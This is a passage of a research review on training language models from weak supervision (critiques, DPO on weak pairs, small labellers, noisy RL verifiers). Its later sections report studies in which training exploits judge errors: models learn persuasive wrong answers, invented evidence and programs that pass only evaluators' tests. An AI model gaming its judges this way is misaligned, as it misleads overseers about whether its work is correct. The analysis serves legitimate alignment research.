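A weak supervisor who cannot answer a question or judge the answers may still be able to suggest what to check. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised. The critique might be that the reasoning is incomplete or that the answer overlooks a condition, with no solution given.

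The researchers tested Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, as the critic of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The tasks were GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Phi-4 had 16 attempts at each question, and the table shows how often at least one was right. In the last three rows, the researchers used the same critique for every attempt at a question, choosing one with the stated effect where possible.

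| Procedure | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new critique for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| A critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| A randomly chosen critique | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| A critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The content of the critique mattered on the science questions, where bad critiques removed the whole benefit. On IFEval, bad critiques still left the model 10 points above its starting score. Much of that gain may come from having a second try, and the experiment has no condition in which the model revises without a critique. Success in at least one of 16 attempts is also a poor measure of how often a single answer is right. The new critiques raised single-attempt accuracy on GPQA only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

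Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critiques. The model first writes an answer. The loss is the KL divergence between the probabilities the model gives for each token in that answer with the critique in view and without it, so the model learns to behave without the critique as it would with it. After each pass through the data, the improved model writes new answers and the weak model criticises them.

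This raised the average score on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7% at its best point. On a set of 121 GPQA questions, with Qwen models in place of Phi-4, the score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The researchers measured these peaks on the test questions themselves, so the peak scores probably overstate what a developer would achieve without correct answers for deciding when to stop.

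The training also depends on reliable labels, because it uses a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. A supervisor who needs critiques because the task is too hard to judge could not tell whether the revised answer is correct. In ILR, a fallible judge decides which new answers to keep. Jin and colleagues did not test whether their method still works with such a judge as the filter, and the harm done by bad critiques on GPQA suggests that the filter's accuracy would matter a great deal.

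## Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The methods in the last section use weak supervision to produce better answers for the model to imitate. Geng and colleagues found that a model can also learn from answers that are not worth imitating, as long as each is paired with a worse one. Their results are the strongest evidence that preference optimisation can work with weak data.

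They call their claim the delta learning hypothesis. Let $\mu(x,y)$ measure the quality of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $M$ be the model to improve. According to the hypothesis, there are natural pairs of answers, with the chosen one better than the rejected one, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what $M$ can already write, so SFT on it harms $M$ or at best does not help.
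2. Preference optimisation on the pair makes $M$ better than the chosen answer.

Intuitively, a model that already writes better answers than the demonstrations has to get worse to match them. Training on comparisons between weak answers may still improve it by moving it in the direction from the worse answer to the better one.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. An experiment in which DPO fails does not contradict it, so the useful question is which pairs work.

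### Weak answers with reliable labels

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. They removed all answers from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. This excluded every model roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring remaining answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one.

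They then took two Llama models that Meta had already finetuned to follow instructions, and trained one copy of each with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
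| DPO on the same pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT mainly hurt the larger model's ability to follow instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 78.2 to 59.9, while its coding score dropped by less than a point. DPO, which used the same answers as comparisons, raised the IFEval score to 81.1. It improved the average score only slightly, but SFT on those answers as demonstrations had lowered the average by almost 8 points.

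In this test, GPT-4, which is far stronger than the models that wrote the answers, chose the better answer in each pair. The result therefore shows that DPO can learn from weak answers, but not that it works when the judge is also weak.

### Counting headings

In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues chose a quality they could measure exactly, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for answers with a set number of headings, checked the number with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings when a prompt asked for bold sections.

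| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings, as the first condition predicts. DPO on pairs with three headings against two increased it almost fourteenfold, to far more than any answer in the data had. The two controls show that this increase depended on the labels. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing.

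The model that used 81 headings did not write better. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, it put almost every word in bold. All the labels were correct by the chosen measure, but a comparison between three headings and two doesn't show that eighty is too many. If headings had been used as a proxy for good organisation, this would have been overoptimisation despite the correct labels.

A third experiment used general quality instead of a style. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers paired each answer with one from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7. Training it with DPO to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. This is the cleanest test of the hypothesis because none of the chosen answers was better than what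 the 8B model could already write. But the gain was only 0.4 points, and some of the 3B model's answers were probably better than the 8B model's answers they were paired with.

### Matching a much stronger supervisor

Lambert and the other Tülu 3 developers had large models answer about 270,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. They then applied DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already undergone SFT on good data.

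Geng and colleagues kept this starting model and the prompts but used no large models and no judge. A small model wrote the chosen answers, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected ones. They assumed the larger of the two models gave the better answer. The table gives averages over eleven tests.

| Comparisons used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score of the 8B model after DPO |
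|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The 3B-over-1.5B pairs did as well as the original data. The lead of 0.4 points means little, because the researchers reported the best of five runs with different random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers did. They got similar results with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The pairs raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, and the data its developers had used raised it to 54.8. Replacing DPO with SimPO also worked, with Tülu scoring 62.4.

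The averages obscure the fact that the data was not weak on MATH, where Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, only 31.2. The chosen answers to mathematics problems were therefore often better than the student could have written, so the rise in its MATH score to 42.6 is poor evidence for the hypothesis. Instruction following provides better evidence. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 on IFEval, below the student's 71.3, yet DPO on its answers raised the student's score to 78.6. Even the pairs from the two smallest Qwen models raised the student's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 66.2.

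Model size does not reliably predict every quality. Across three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 58% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the 1.5B model. After DPO on pairs from these two models, the student's resistance fell from 90% to 75%. Geng and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught the student to resist less. The prompts may also have contributed, since the original Tülu 3 data lowered resistance to 79%.

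### How large the difference has to be

To measure the effect of the quality difference, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each dataset, the larger model supplied the chosen answers. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average score difference in each dataset with the student's performance after DPO.

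Performance rose as the difference increased to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Its chosen answers scored 4.44 on average, compared with 3.98 for those of Qwen 2.5 3B. Both datasets had differences above 0.55, which would explain why the better answers brought no advantage.

The quality of the chosen answers still mattered when it was very low. Pairs of answers from 1.5B and 0.5B models helped less than the difference between them predicted, perhaps because the 1.5B model was so much weaker than the student. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. Even so, DPO with chosen answers from a 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from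 a 72B model. The student had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so it probably had less to gain from more SFT.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable, which DPO allows. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B and 14B models are also both much stronger than the student, and training on pairs of their answers did not push it below its starting score.

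### A proof for a simpler case

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression, where a model sorts data points into two classes. Each model can be represented as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. The model assigns a point to one class if the point lies on the arrow's side of a dividing plane, and to the other class otherwise. The correct rule is also an arrow. In their setting, a model's error rate is its angle from the correct arrow divided by 180°, so a model 36° away is wrong 20% of the time.

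For every data point, two teachers each assign a label, and the student learns to prefer the label from the more accurate teacher. Nobody checks whether that label is correct. If the teachers agree, their labels cancel and the student learns nothing. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. With all arrows scaled to length one, the average update moves the student in the direction

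$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher's arrow and $\theta_r$ the worse teacher's. The better teacher's arrow reaches further in the correct direction, so $v$ always points partly the right way, however bad both teachers are. But $v$ also has a sideways part, which comes from the teachers' errors.

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the sideways parts of the same three arrows. A short period of training improves the student if

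$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle.$$

The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side is large when the better teacher shares the student's error and the worse one does not.

In two dimensions, an arrow can miss the correct direction only to the left or to the right. Suppose the student is 36° too far left, which makes it 80% accurate. The better teacher is 54° off (70% accurate), and the worse one is 72° off (60% accurate). The table shows the student's accuracy after it moves by $0.2v$, and where it would end up if training never stopped.

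| Better teacher's error | Worse teacher's error | After a short period of training | After endless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 81.7% | 85% |
| Right | Right | 80.3% | 85% |
| Right | Left | 91.5% | 55% |
| Left | Right | 73.7% | 55% |

The student can therefore surpass both teachers, though not in every case. If the student and the better teacher both err to the left and the worse teacher errs to the right, preferring the better teacher reinforces the student's error, so the student gets worse immediately. If the better teacher errs to the right and the worse teacher to the left, the same student improves quickly but eventually overshoots the correct direction.

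In a space with thousands of dimensions, the sideways parts of two arrows with unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side of the condition is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with the same three accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers would improve the student. They fix each teacher's accuracy and otherwise draw the teachers at random, which makes the errors nearly unrelated. This assumption may fail for language models, which learn from much the same text and often make the same mistakes. The student can still learn from teachers that share its mistakes, because an error that both teachers share equally with the student cancels out of $e_c-e_r$.

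The proof guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. A calculation from the same formulas, not in the paper, shows that when the errors of the student and the two teachers are all perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to only about 80.2%. It then falls, and would drop to 57%, below both teachers, if training continued indefinitely. The student can improve much more if the teachers make the same kind of mistake to different degrees. Their errors then mostly cancel, and a student whose own error is unrelated to theirs could reach 87%. This may be one reason why pairing two sizes of the same model works well, but that is a conjecture. The training in the proof also has no reference model or KL penalty, and the eventual decline can be avoided only by stopping early enough.

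### A small model as the labeller

Geng and colleagues combined weak answers with labels that were mostly right. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested weak labels on existing answers. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on part of the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. Larger students were then trained with SFT on the answers it preferred, followed by DPO on its comparisons.

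A separate reward model scored the students' answers. Students trained on OPT-125M's labels did as well as students trained on the original human labels for the same pairs, or slightly better. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the two kinds of student won about equally often. Using a larger labeller made little difference, and OPT-125M outperformed GPT-4, which had received instructions but no training on the dataset.

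OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones only 60.6% of the time. Flipping 39.4% of the human labels at random would have removed most of the signal, but OPT-125M's labels differed from the human ones mainly when the two answers were close in quality. The table shows how much higher the reward model scored the preferred answer, on average. The last row is a calculation, not a result from the paper.

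| Source of the labels | Match with the human labels | Average advantage of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 1.52 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 1.23 |
| People, with 39.4% of labels flipped at random | 60.6% | 0.32 |

OPT-125M's labels differed from human labels on almost 40% of pairs, but the average advantage was only a fifth smaller. Where the labels differed, the reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44% of the time. A labeller's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from its labels, because that also depends on how much worse the wrongly preferred answers are.

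The evaluation is weakened by using the same reward model to score the students and measure label quality. If that model's preferences match OPT-125M's in ways that people's don't, it will overstate both student performance and label quality. Tao and Li repeated the comparison with two other reward models and found the same pattern.

They also trained a student only on the pairs where OPT-125M's label disagreed with the human one. It scored 4.01, compared with 2.23 for the untrained model and 4.84 for a student trained on all the pairs. The whole gain could have come from SFT rather than from DPO learning from wrong labels, because the student had also been trained to imitate the chosen answers, which had an average score of 5.17.

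The answers that OPT-125M preferred in the full set scored 5.63 on average, higher than the student's own answers even after DPO. Unlike Geng and colleagues' experiments, this one therefore doesn't show a student surpassing the answers it learned from.

### Giving confident labels more weight

If a small model errs mainly on close pairs, its confidence should help to identify the labels worth learning from. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) develops this idea. The researchers trained a small model to score answers, using 30% of a set of human comparisons, and had it label the remaining 70%. They then multiplied each pair's DPO loss by

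$$2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the small model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1 and 0.91 when they differ by 3.

The table gives how often a reward model scored each student's answer higher after DPO than before it, averaged over three datasets. A rate of 50% means that DPO added nothing.

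| Labels used for DPO | OPT-13B, labelled by OPT-125M | Qwen2.5-14B, labelled by Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.4% | 73.7% |
| Small model, using Tao and Li's method | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Small model, weighted by confidence | 60.3% | 75.6% |

DPO improved on SFT in all six cases, even in the four where a model with at most 500 million parameters supplied the labels. Results for individual tasks were less consistent. On summaries of Reddit posts, an OPT-1.3B student trained with Tao and Li's method beat its SFT version only 44.7% of the time, so DPO made it worse. With confidence weighting, it won 59.5% of the time.

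Part of the improvement comes from the labeller, which the two methods train differently. On HH-RLHF and its two subsets, labels from Tao and Li's method agreed with people 52% to 57% of the time, while those from the new scoring model agreed 63% to 69% of the time. The weights also seem to contribute. When the researchers kept the Qwen labeller but used milder weights, between 0.5 and 1, the average on HH-RLHF and its subsets fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. They ran each experiment only once, so differences of one or two points are uncertain.

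Both methods require a supervisor who can label some comparisons reliably enough to train the small model. They reduce the number of human labels needed but don't help with tasks that people cannot judge at all.

### Why the experiments disagree

The SFT results are compatible because Ye and colleagues started from pretrained models, which weak demonstrations could improve, while Geng and colleagues started from models that already wrote better answers than the demonstrations. Geng and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the quality of the demonstrations, and SFT helped only when they came from a model stronger than the student.

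The results for DPO are harder to reconcile, because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Ye and colleagues | Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3 experiment | Tao and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO | Pretrained, then SFT on a small model's flawed answers | Already finetuned on good data | Pretrained, then SFT on answers that OPT-125M preferred |
| Who wrote the pairs | The student | Two smaller models | Existing answers from a public dataset |
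| Quality difference | Large if one answer is right and the other wrong, otherwise often small | Above 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the best dataset | Large where OPT-125M agreed with people, small where it did not |
| Who decided which answer was better | A small model | Nobody, since the larger model's answer always won | A small model |

Label accuracy has the best experimental support. When Ye and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with correct ones, keeping the student and the flawed demonstrations the same, DPO began to work. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as the better one, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size rule, so the disagreements did little harm there.

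Label accuracy alone can't explain the difference in results, since DPO also worked for Tao and Li with labels that matched people's only 61% of the time. The kind of task may explain it. In conversation, a labeller may often misrank two answers that are almost equally good, which does little harm. In mathematics, when one answer is right and the other wrong, every mistake rewards the wrong one. This is still a conjecture, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of task with the same labeller.

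The two answers don't have to come from different models. A student's own answers can work well if one is reliably better than the other by the chosen measure, as the experiment with headings shows. Changing the source also didn't make DPO work when Ye and colleagues tried pairs from two separately trained models, and pairs of a new answer and an old demonstration. Geng and colleagues' source did make it possible to label pairs without a judge. Anyone can guess from the models' sizes whether a 3B model or a 1.5B model gave the better answer to a prompt, but two samples from the same student can't be labelled this way.

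Researchers have only partly tested the effect of the starting model. Ye and colleagues found that DPO gained more after SFT on correct demonstrations, but they tested this with correct comparisons. Weak comparisons helped slightly in *Learning from Saturated Data*, where the model had not first learned a weaker model's mistakes. Geng and colleagues always began with competently finetuned models, so they didn't test whether DPO on weak answers would repair a badly finetuned one.

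Geng and colleagues showed that the size of the quality difference predicts the benefit in their own setting, but nobody has varied it in the setting of Ye and colleagues. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of label accuracy. If the two answers in every pair differ by 1 point and the preferred one is better 80% of the time, the average difference is 0.6, the same as for pairs that differ by 0.6 and always have the correct label. The threshold of 0.55 is an average of this kind, so it may reflect large differences, accurate labels or both. Confidence filters have the same ambiguity, because the pairs on which a judge is most confident probably have both larger differences and more accurate labels.

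The amount of training and the strength of the penalty differed too. In the Tülu 3 experiment, Geng and colleagues trained on 100,000 pairs or more, while each round of DPO in the mathematics experiments of Ye and colleagues used fewer than 2,000. More pairs average out random errors but not systematic ones. Geng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 or 10, but their loss divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. For answers of about 700 tokens, this corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.01 in the standard loss, which is a weak penalty. Tao and Li also got their best results with small values, 0.05 and 0.1. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, small values made the student worse when it trained on the judge's labels. A weak penalty can therefore work with weak data, but it gives the student little protection against systematic errors in the labels.

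One experiment could distinguish between several of these explanations. In Ye and colleagues' setting, the student after SFT is more accurate than the small model that wrote its demonstrations. A researcher could pair the student's answer to each new prompt with the small model's answer and always label the student's as preferred, without using a judge. If DPO then improved the student, the judge's labels would be the likely cause of the original failure. If it did not, the student's flawed starting point would be a more plausible cause, although the difference between the two models might also be too small to learn from.

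Geng and colleagues suggest other ways to create a difference without judging finished answers, such as damaging an answer or having people make small improvements to a weak one. Someone who cannot tell whether a proof is correct can still delete a step from it and be fairly sure the result is worse. Such pairs would have accurate labels, but the model would learn from them only to avoid the kinds of damage the supervisor thought to introduce.

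## Reinforcement learning against an unreliable judge

Most of the evidence so far about weak comparisons comes from DPO. It may not carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a reward model, a program or some other judge keeps scoring the model's new answers. The difference is one of degree, since Ye and colleagues also had their student write new answers before each round of DPO. In *AlpacaFarm*, DPO and PPO did equally well on the same noisy simulated labels, but that was a single setting. The evidence on whether the DPO findings carry over therefore comes mainly from studies of reinforcement learning alone.

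### How training finds the judge's mistakes

The standard demonstration of overoptimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the small reward models' scores kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose and then fell.

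The labels in that experiment were accurate by definition, because the large reward model's scores were the standard for what counted as good. The small reward models still made errors, since each had learned from a limited number of comparisons. A reward model also gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors don't average out during training as a person's occasional slips might. A weak supervisor's mistakes add to these errors.

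This example shows how training exploits the judge's errors. Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 40% of the time, gives a plainly wrong answer 59% of the time, and gives a wrong but persuasive answer 1% of the time. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones. The reward is the probability of approval. The table applies the formula for the best model under the penalised objective.

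| $\beta$ | Answers approved | Answers correct | Answers persuasive but wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51% | 40% | 1% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 85% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 89% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 67% | 33% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 2% | 98% | 95% |

With a fairly strong penalty, training mostly replaces plainly wrong answers with correct ones, so even this judge is useful. As the penalty weakens, persuasive wrong answers come to dominate, because the judge approves them slightly more often than correct ones. Approval rises in every row, so a developer who sees only the judge's verdicts could not tell when to stop. Measuring the judge's accuracy on the original model's answers, which is 73%, would not reveal the problem either, because few of those answers are persuasive errors.

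The rarity of persuasive wrong answers also explains why it matters that reinforcement learning generates new answers during training. In a fixed set of pairs from the original model, only about 2% would contain a persuasive wrong answer, so DPO would train on few pairs in which the judge preferred one. In reinforcement learning, each approval makes such answers more common, which gives the judge more of them to approve.

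The last column rises from the start, even while the model is becoming more accurate, because training removes the errors that the judge can detect and leaves the harder ones. A rise in how often the judge misses the remaining errors therefore does not prove that the model has become worse.

### People judging answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on human judges using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a long passage, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

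The researchers first finetuned Llama-2-7B on human arguments and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on correct programs, then trained both with PPO. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

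Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after PPO. The table shows how their judgements changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
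|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO than on earlier ones.

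After PPO, the model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the pre-PPO model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The post-PPO programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests.

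When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This control indicates that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

Later work casts doubt on how far the main result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. The training code cut off some of the text the models needed, including about 35% of the programming prompts. Chandna and colleagues point out that a model without the evidence has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it can gain approval only by becoming more persuasive.

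Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. After they switched to Llama 3.1 and made the set-up somewhat more realistic, the model no longer learned to mislead, but it learned little else. After they also fixed the bugs, PPO appeared to make the model much more accurate. They do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

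Nobody has rerun the other two settings, so their figures are in doubt. The two accounts are compatible with the calculation above, where correct answers spread at first because the model already gave many of them. If the model could not give correct answers, nearly all the gain in approval would have to come from persuasion. The original experiment may therefore be unrepresentative of ordinary training but more representative of training on tasks beyond the model's ability.

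### When wrong verdicts slow learning and when they reverse it

For many mathematics and programming tasks, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The program compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs a set of tests, and it can make mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects.

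Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when such errors merely slow learning and when they change its result. Their answer depends on one number,

$$J = 1 - \rho_{\text{FN}} - \rho_{\text{FP}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{FN}}$ and $\rho_{\text{FP}}$ are the false-negative and false-positive rates. A correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho_{\text{FN}}$ and a wrong one earns $\rho_{\text{FP}}$, so $J$ is the average advantage of being correct. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the averages are 0.8 and 0.1 and $J$ is 0.7. When both rates equal $e$, $J$ is $1-2e$, the same factor as for random flips in comparisons.

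They analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. In a simplified version of the algorithm, it changes at the rate

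$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive. If $J$ is positive, the wrong answers therefore die out however noisy the verdicts are, and if $J$ is negative they take over. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, accuracy on new problems also rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

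Noise can still make learning much slower. With no false negatives, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, so cutting the wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3.2 times as much training. With any constant rate of false negatives, $p$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$, and the same reduction takes 10 times as much. By then nearly all the answers are correct, and most of the variation in reward comes from correct answers that the program rejects.

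If the model never solves a problem, $p = 1$ and stays at 1 under the formula, so reinforcement learning, like DPO, cannot help with that problem.

The result also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, although training can change them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), cites tests in which language models used as judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose a judge starts with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. If the model learns to open every answer with such a phrase and the false-positive rate rises to 66.8%, $J$ falls from 0.7 to 0.13.

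In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, the human judges' verdicts on QuALITY answers had probably become worse than useless as a reward by the end of training. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the judges approved 65.1% of wrong answers and misjudged 58.5% of all answers. If the first figure holds for all wrong answers, $J$ could be positive only if the model chose correctly on fewer than about 22% of questions, whereas guessing between the two options would get about 50% right. The same calculation for the programs gives a positive $J$.

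### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for known error rates. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_{\text{FP}}}{1-\rho_{\text{FN}}-\rho_{\text{FP}}}.$$

At rates of 0.1 and 0.2, this correction turns a reward of 1 into 1.29 and a reward of 0 into −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct answers and exactly 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect program. rDPO applies the same idea to comparisons. When the verdicts are very noisy, both methods divide by a small number, which magnifies random variation.

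The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_{\text{FN}}$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_{\text{FN}}-1$, which here are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The wrong answers become less probable, so the correct ones become more probable.

In tests with these two error rates, both corrections brought Qwen and Llama models close to the results of training on clean rewards. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the backward correction, so the researchers pass the corrected values directly to the update. The corrected runs therefore also scale rewards differently from the uncorrected ones, which may account for part of the gain.

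In a harder experiment, the errors depended on the answer's format. The program accepted 20% of wrong answers regardless of format, but it rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in awkward ones. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

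$J$ is positive for both kinds of format, so the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts slow progress in the uncorrected run, but the model got worse. Something their simplified algorithm leaves out must also matter. The test was also milder than it looks, because the rewards favoured correct answers on average. Even a correct answer in an awkward format received an average of 0.55, against 0.2 for any wrong answer.

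Cai and colleagues also trained models on the verdicts of real judges. The table gives average scores on the same six tests. In the rows with appeals, a small language model rechecked some answers the rule-based program had rejected.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| Rule-based program | 41.1% | 15.9% |
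| Language model as judge | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| Program with appeals | 39.3% | 14.1% |
| Program, with appeals used for the forward correction | 43.1% | 17.3% |

Rewards from the language-model judge worked much worse than rewards from the program, and left Llama below its starting score. One likely reason is that the two judges make different kinds of mistakes. A rule-based program mainly rejects correct answers in unexpected forms, which wastes good attempts but gives the model being trained nothing to exploit except a preference for standard formats. A language model that accepts wrong answers rewards whatever features led it to accept them. $J$ weights the two kinds of error equally, so it doesn't reflect this difference until the false-positive rate has already risen.

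### When the reference answer is wrong

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly incorrect answers with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and found that at least 16% were correct.

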